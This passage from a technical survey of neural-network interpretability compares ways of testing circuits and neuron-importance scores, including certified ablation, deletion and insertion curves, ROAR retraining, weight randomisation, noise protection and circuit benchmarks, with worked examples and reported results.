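Here f(x) is the full network's output, f_C(x; a) is the circuit's output when the discarded neurons have activations a, and δ is the tolerated difference. H(Z) contains every set of activations that the discarded neurons take on inputs in a continuous region Z. Joining the network and the circuit into one larger network lets the verifier check the condition by bounding the difference between the two outputs over the whole region.

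This restricts the adversary in another way, because all the replacement values have to come from the same input. In the 100-neuron example, the adversary could switch off the positive half alone only if some input in Z did so.

They also built circuits with ordinary zero and mean ablation and checked them against the same condition.

| Images | Unit | Zero-ablation circuits that pass | Mean-ablation circuits that pass | Average size: zero, mean, certified | Time to certify |
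|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | neurons | 58% | 56% | 20, 19, 17 | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | channels | 46% | 33% | 65, 64, 66 | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | channels | 38% | 41% | 33, 33, 34 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | channels | 57% | 63% | 6, 5, 5 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary circuits took less than a second each. The certified ones are hardly any larger, whereas in VPD's pronoun experiment robustness came with an increase from 6 subcomponents to 150. The networks and units differ, but one likely reason for the contrast is that replacement values from a single real input can do much less damage than freely chosen masks.

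That restriction may mean losing a useful guarantee. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, a property researchers need if they want to merge explanations. But the proof assumes that any mixture of activations from two inputs is also an allowed replacement. If one input switches off the positive half of the 100 neurons and another leaves the negative half on, the adversary may combine them, and the shift of 5 is possible again.

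Guarantees can also fall far below a network's real performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe a proof as an ablation that gives every unexplained part its most harmful value. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running them on all 16.8 million inputs showed that their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. A proof based on how the networks work needed about four million times less computation but guaranteed only 95.3 percent, and an even shorter proof guaranteed 70.2 percent.

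The first check had covered every input, so the missing 30 percentage points do not reflect actual errors. They come from small terms that Gross and colleagues could not explain, so their proof had to allow for the worst combination of them. When they set one of these terms to zero, accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent. This is the 100-neuron problem in trained networks, and here ordinary ablation describes their behaviour far better than the worst case does.

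Proofs about larger models currently need a restricted task and a modified model. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a three-connection circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and no change of up to 0.01 in each final activation can reverse that choice. The second result follows from a simple condition:

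m > 0.01 × Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

Here m is the correct mark's lead over the incorrect one, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights from final activation i to the two marks. The sum is the most damage that many small changes can do together.

To make such proofs possible, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced the circuit's attention with a short program and retrained part of the modified model, so the guarantee covers the rebuilt model, not the original. There is also a known counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts.

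Random sampling can sometimes provide a worst-case guarantee too. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) wanted circuits that stay the same when the examples used to find them change. In their main image experiments, they delete each example with probability 0.6, rerun the circuit search 1,000 times and keep only the components that, with high confidence, would appear in more than 95 percent of such runs. If one example changes, it is still deleted 60 percent of the time, so the change can lower a component's share by at most 40 points, which leaves it above 55 percent and still in the majority. Two changes could lower it by 64 points, so the guarantee covers only one.

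In ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified circuits kept 34 percent of the channels and reached 95 percent accuracy, while uncertified circuits kept 70 percent and reached 83 percent. However, the full network reached only 78 percent. The test gives each class's circuit only images of that class, so a circuit that always answered with that class could score 100 percent. The guarantee concerns which components the search selects, so a search that reliably selected the wrong ones would also satisfy it.

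### Which test suits which purpose

Random ablation is the better guide to what a network normally does, provided researchers average the losses and also report a high percentile. Combinations that no input ever produces can dominate the worst case, as they did in the tiny transformers. Random ablation is not enough for someone who plans to edit a network, because an edit targets deliberately chosen components and may disrupt a cancellation that random masks miss. The closest test of such an edit is an adversary that has to use one mask on many texts. A safety guarantee requires a proof that covers every input and intervention an opponent could choose.

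For VPD, a fairly simple experiment would show whether the long attacks expose real flaws. Researchers could apply the mask values that a 160-step attack finds on one batch to new texts. If the divergence stays near 25, the flaws are systematic and random masks understated them. If it falls close to the level under random masks, the attack mostly fitted noise in the first batch.

A second experiment would compare the two tests as guides to editing. Researchers could take decompositions that differ in their random and adversarial losses and use them to make several hundred realistic edits, such as removing the subcomponents for one subject. They would then measure the damage on unrelated texts. Whichever loss predicted that damage more accurately would be the better guide.

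## How measures of neuron importance are tested

Because the right importance scores are unknown, most tests ablate the highest-scoring neurons or pixels and measure how much performance drops. But many importance measures also rely on ablation, so a measure and its test can share errors. If setting a neuron to zero makes it look essential only because zero is an unnatural value for it, a test that also uses zero will wrongly confirm the score.

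### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes neurons (or pixels) from the highest-ranked to the lowest and records the output after each removal. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the neurons in the same order. With a good ranking, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. A common score is the average output during insertion minus the average output during deletion.

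Suppose three neurons add 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to an output of 1. If the ranking puts the largest first, insertion gives an output of 0.6, then 0.9, then 1, and deletion leaves an output of 0.4, then 0.1, then 0. The averages are 0.83 and 0.17, so the score is 0.67. Reversing the ranking gives a score of 0.

The score is less reliable when neurons interact. Suppose y = max(h1 × h2, 0.6 × h3) and all three activations are 1. The output of 1 comes from h1 and h2, so removing h3 alone does not change it.

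| Ranking | Output during insertion | Output during deletion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.27 |
| h1, h3, h2 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| h3, h1, h2 | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |

The ranking that puts h3 first scores best, although h3 is only a backup. The best single neuron to keep is h3, but the best pair is h1 and h2, so no single ranking can select the best set at both sizes.

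A method from October 2026 optimises these curves directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a small network to score the pixels of an image for a fixed classifier. Training repeats these steps:

1. The small network reads the classifier's internal activations and gives every pixel a score.
2. Add random noise to the scores and keep the top k pixels, with k drawn at random.
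3. Replace the other pixels with zeros, a blurred version of the image or random values.
4. Run the classifier, and adjust the small network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier had originally predicted.

Because k is equally likely to take any value, the average probability in step 4 estimates the average height of the insertion curve.

Møller and colleagues tested the method, Ra-NEM, on four image classifiers. Its average score was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE (which scores pixels by trying many random masks), 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for plain gradients. It came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. The scores depended on the replacement value. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, although it scored higher than RISE and integrated gradients with both.

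A high score shows that the top-ranked pixels can restore the prediction when particular values replace the rest. It is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on those pixels in ordinary images, because Ra-NEM's training searched for pixels with this effect. Similar searches produced the swirls on the cup and the misleading pruned circuits. Ra-NEM is less able to exploit the quirks of a single image, though, because after training it scores each new image in one pass instead of running a new search.

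Møller and colleagues also measured the smallest share of pixels whose removal changes the predicted class. For ResNet50, this was 17 percent with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24 percent with RISE's. The test replaces pixels with zeros, as Ra-NEM's training often did, so it adds little independent evidence. Replacing them with a value never used in that training would be a better check.

### Removing pixels and retraining

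Hooker and colleagues object to ordinary deletion tests because the classifier was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing. Accuracy may fall for this reason even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Their alternative, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the less accurate the new network should be.

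Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but retraining from scratch on such images raised it to 63.5 percent. More than four-fifths of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, and the rest from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative about the label, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, so this worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

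The ROAR experiments used three sets of photographs, with five networks trained for each ranking and each amount of removal. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU) did worse than random rankings. Plain SmoothGrad, which averaged 15 noisy estimates, did no better than random, and for gradients and integrated gradients it did worse than a single estimate. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

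This is evidence against the idea that averaging gradients over noise reveals the important pixels. The squared version's success also does not come mainly from ignoring the gradient's sign, because squaring a single estimate improved it to only slightly better than random.

Hooker and colleagues do not know why the two variants work so well, but they noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. A retrained network may be able to fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, which would favour rankings that remove compact regions. Another bias could work in the opposite direction, because according to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, it could recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

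Like Shah and colleagues' retraining test, ROAR finds pixels that contain information about the label, whether or not the original network used that information. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The problem would be worse for neurons, because a network retrained without certain neurons could learn to perform the same function with others. The test would then show whether the neurons are replaceable, not whether the original network uses them.

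### Randomising the weights

If a score describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the new pixel maps with the original. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

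Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. Suppose three pixels have values of 0, 0.1 and 5. If the trained network's gradients are 2, −1 and 0.5, the scores are 0, −0.1 and 2.5. If the randomised network's gradients are −1, 2 and −0.8, the scores are 0, 0.2 and −4. The ranking by absolute score is the same,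 although the gradients are unrelated.

The same thing can happen with hidden neurons. If a researcher randomises only the layers after a neuron, its activation stays the same, so neurons with large activations tend to keep large activation-times-gradient scores.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a score is right, because it shows only that the score depends on the weights. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would also pass, and a method with very noisy gradients can pass too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth, which would add noise to its gradients. It also suggests that the test's result depends on how the researcher randomises the weights.

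Failing the test can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. Its earlier failure therefore depended partly on the choice of images.

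Ra-NEM passed this test. The rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation was 0.051, which makes it unlikely that the small network had just learned to outline objects. Passing does not rule out artefacts, because artefacts depend on the weights as much as real mechanisms do. For learned masks, a more demanding control is to repeat the whole search on a random network, or on a task the network never learned, such as the made-up pronoun rule. If the search still succeeds, its success on the real task is weak evidence that the mask reflects a real mechanism.

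### Protecting neurons from noise

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, used a test designed for hidden neurons. Their method, NeuCEPT, looks for the smallest set of neurons in a layer that contains all the layer's information about the output. If the set is right, the network should keep working when noise mostly affects the other neurons. The test has four steps:

1. Give each selected neuron a score s of 1 and every other neuron a score of 0.
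2. Draw a random number δ between 0 and 1 for each neuron.
3. Multiply it by 2^(−γs), where γ sets the strength of the protection. With γ = 3, the selected neurons receive an eighth of the noise they would otherwise get.
4. Rescale the noise to a chosen overall level, add it to the activations and measure accuracy.

Vu and colleagues ran the test on a small network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, and on a larger one that separates animals from objects. They used the same random draws for every method. In most comparisons, protecting the neurons chosen by NeuCEPT preserved more accuracy than protecting those chosen by four gradient-based methods.

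An advantage of this test is that it leaves the unselected neurons on. In the earlier network y = h1 − h2, deleting h2 created a false detector of male names. Protecting h1 and adding noise to h2 doesn't create one, because h2 still cancels h1.

The noise can nevertheless produce activations that the network never encounters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on every real input, but its weight to the output is 10. Noise of 0.5 would shift the output by 5, so protecting this neuron from noise would preserve accuracy even though the network never uses it. Neurons also operate on different scales, so the same noise is negligible for an activation that normally varies by 100 and overwhelming for one that varies by 0.1. Replacing each activation with a value that the same neuron takes on another input would avoid both problems.

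### Networks with known mechanisms

Another option is to test a method on a network whose mechanism is known. Vu and colleagues tried to create one by training a network to recognise all ten digits and then retraining it to tell odd from even. They expected it to keep distinguishing the five odd digits internally. When they grouped images of even digits by the activations of the neurons NeuCEPT selected, the groups matched the individual digits best when there were five groups. The match was also consistently better than in a network trained only to tell odd from even, whereas some gradient-based methods showed no difference between the two networks at certain layers. But the retrained network may not use the digit's identity to reach its answer, since neurons can carry information that has no effect on the output.

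There is less doubt about how a transformer works when it has been compiled from a short program. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied a compiled transformer that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter. Zero ablation destroys that information, so under this method the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs, so under this second method the connection can be left out.

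Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding methods against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, where removing a component means setting its output to zero. All three appeared to make mistakes. But the methods replace a component's output with its value on other inputs, or estimate the effect of doing so. All three were perfect on the two programs tested when compared with the circuit that is correct under that kind of replacement. The correct circuit therefore depends on what counts as removing a component, even in a fully understood network. Compiled networks are also tiny and have less redundancy and interference than trained networks, so success on them may not carry over.

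The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes InterpBench, which consists of small transformers with known circuits, and four ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe how MIB scores a circuit C in an ordinary model N:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered prompt. Components outside the circuit take their values from the altered prompt, and in the empty circuit, ∅, all components do. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit being tested, f is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. MIB calculates f for circuits of nine sizes and reports both the average distance of f from 1, called the circuit-model distance (CMD), and the average of f, called the circuit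 performance ratio (CPR).

The results below are for methods that rank connections between components. The last two columns give CMD, for which lower is better.

| Method | Known circuits (higher is better) | Mary and John task, GPT-2 small | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, values from the altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
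| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | not reported |
| Gradients averaged along a path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Every method did much better than a random ranking. On the Mary and John task, attribution patching did about ten times better with values from the altered prompt than with means or optimal constants. On the known circuits, means and optimal constants did slightly better. This suggests that the large lead on the Mary and John task came mostly from using the same ablation as MIB, which also uses values from the altered prompt. Averaging gradients along a path gave the best result in the table on the known circuits, but the worst result on the science questions apart from the random ranking.

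Both summaries have flaws. CPR rewards circuits that outperform the full model. Its highest value was 3.20, for circuits in Gemma-2 whose average score was about three times that of the full model. Such circuits probably leave out components that normally suppress the right answer. CMD penalises this, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will add them to the circuit early, which lowers f and worsens CMD. For example, if four components contribute −4, 3, 3 and 2, adding them in order of absolute size makes the running total −4, −1, 2 and 4, so the small circuits score badly even though the ranking is right.

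Arora and colleagues note that MIB's circuits consist of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so researchers can learn little from its results about methods that score single neurons. But the number of known circuits is growing. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight cases based on compiled transformers to InterpBench and uses known circuits to train a network that predicts circuits in new models. Researchers who train on known circuits have to keep some back for testing, as this project did.

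### Stability across prompts and ablations

When the right answer is unknown, researchers can at least check whether small changes to an experiment alter the result. Miller and colleagues did this for the best-known circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had replaced whole components outside the circuit with their means, and reported that the circuit recovers 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the individual connections outside the circuit, the median recovery rose well above 100 percent. Using values from other prompts as replacements gave lower scores than using means. Calculating the means over a larger set of prompts raised the score, as did changing the order of the names in the sentence.

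The faithfulness score also depended on whether preferences were averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75 + 200)/2, or 138 percent. The circuit's discoverers had averaged first, which gave the lower figure. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues also compared the ablation procedures in seven earlier projects and found that no two were the same, so the projects' faithfulness scores are not directly comparable.

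The circuits found can change with the examples used to find them. Anani and colleagues cite evidence that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changes the circuits found by averaging gradients along a path. To improve its circuits, one team in the MIB shared task repeatedly resampled the training examples and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. With this and other changes to how it selected connections, the team's CMD was close to the best on most tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. MIB has only 110 training examples for that task, which may be too few to resample.

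In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured stability for single neurons and larger components across six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 percent of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half the prompts. They then set the circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and makeup.

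The tests used two scoring methods. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path, and RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total score from layer to layer.

| | Attention heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's selected units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |
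| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task | 23% | 16% |

The circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were whole blocks of neurons, which probably do work that every task needs. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. One neuron circuit failed, since ablating the neurons selected for the Mary and John task did not change accuracy on that task.

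The size of the selection may explain some of the inconsistency. Ten percent of the neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to preserve a model's subject-verb agreement. Many of the selected neurons probably had tiny scores, so their order could change easily. But neurons recurred much less often than larger components at every size Li and Subramani tried, including 1 percent. The inclusion threshold also mattered. When they required a neuron to appear for 85 percent of the prompts instead of half, the damage beyond that of the random set fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19.

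The disagreement between scoring methods is more worrying. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent on average, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23 percent. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, which a researcher who used only one method would not have noticed.

Stable results can still be inaccurate. Results can also vary without the circuit being wrong, because when neurons are redundant, more than one set of them can be enough to perform the task. A low specificity score may also be correct if the model reuses the same components for many tasks.

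### Which errors each test can expose

The tests miss different errors, so a claim about importance is stronger when it passes several tests that use different ablations. None of the six reliably detects many small effects that cancel out, so adversarial ablation is a useful addition. Searching for worst-case inputs can also reveal failures that averages hide.

| Test | Gradient noise | Off-distribution ablation | Cancellation | Overfitted masks |
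|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Yes, if noise has pushed unimportant units up the ranking | Only by comparing several replacement values | Only if the ranking separates the cancelling units | No, if the mask was trained with the same ablation |
| Removal and retraining | Yes, for input pixels | Yes, because the new network learns to expect the replacement value | No, because the new network need not have the same cancellation | Partly, if the chosen pixels contain little information about the label |
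| Weight randomisation | No, because noisy scores also change | No | No | Only if the researcher repeats the whole search on the random network |
| Noise protection | Yes, if noise has led to the wrong neurons being protected | No, because the added noise can itself be unnatural | Large cancelling pairs, but not many small effects | Yes, if the mask works only when other neurons are off |
| Known mechanisms | Yes | Yes, if the known answer specifies what removal means | Only if the test network contains cancelling units | Yes, but only in the test network |
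| Stability and specificity | Yes, if scores change between similar prompts | Yes, if the researcher varies the replacement value | No | Partly, because different searches may exploit the same loophole |
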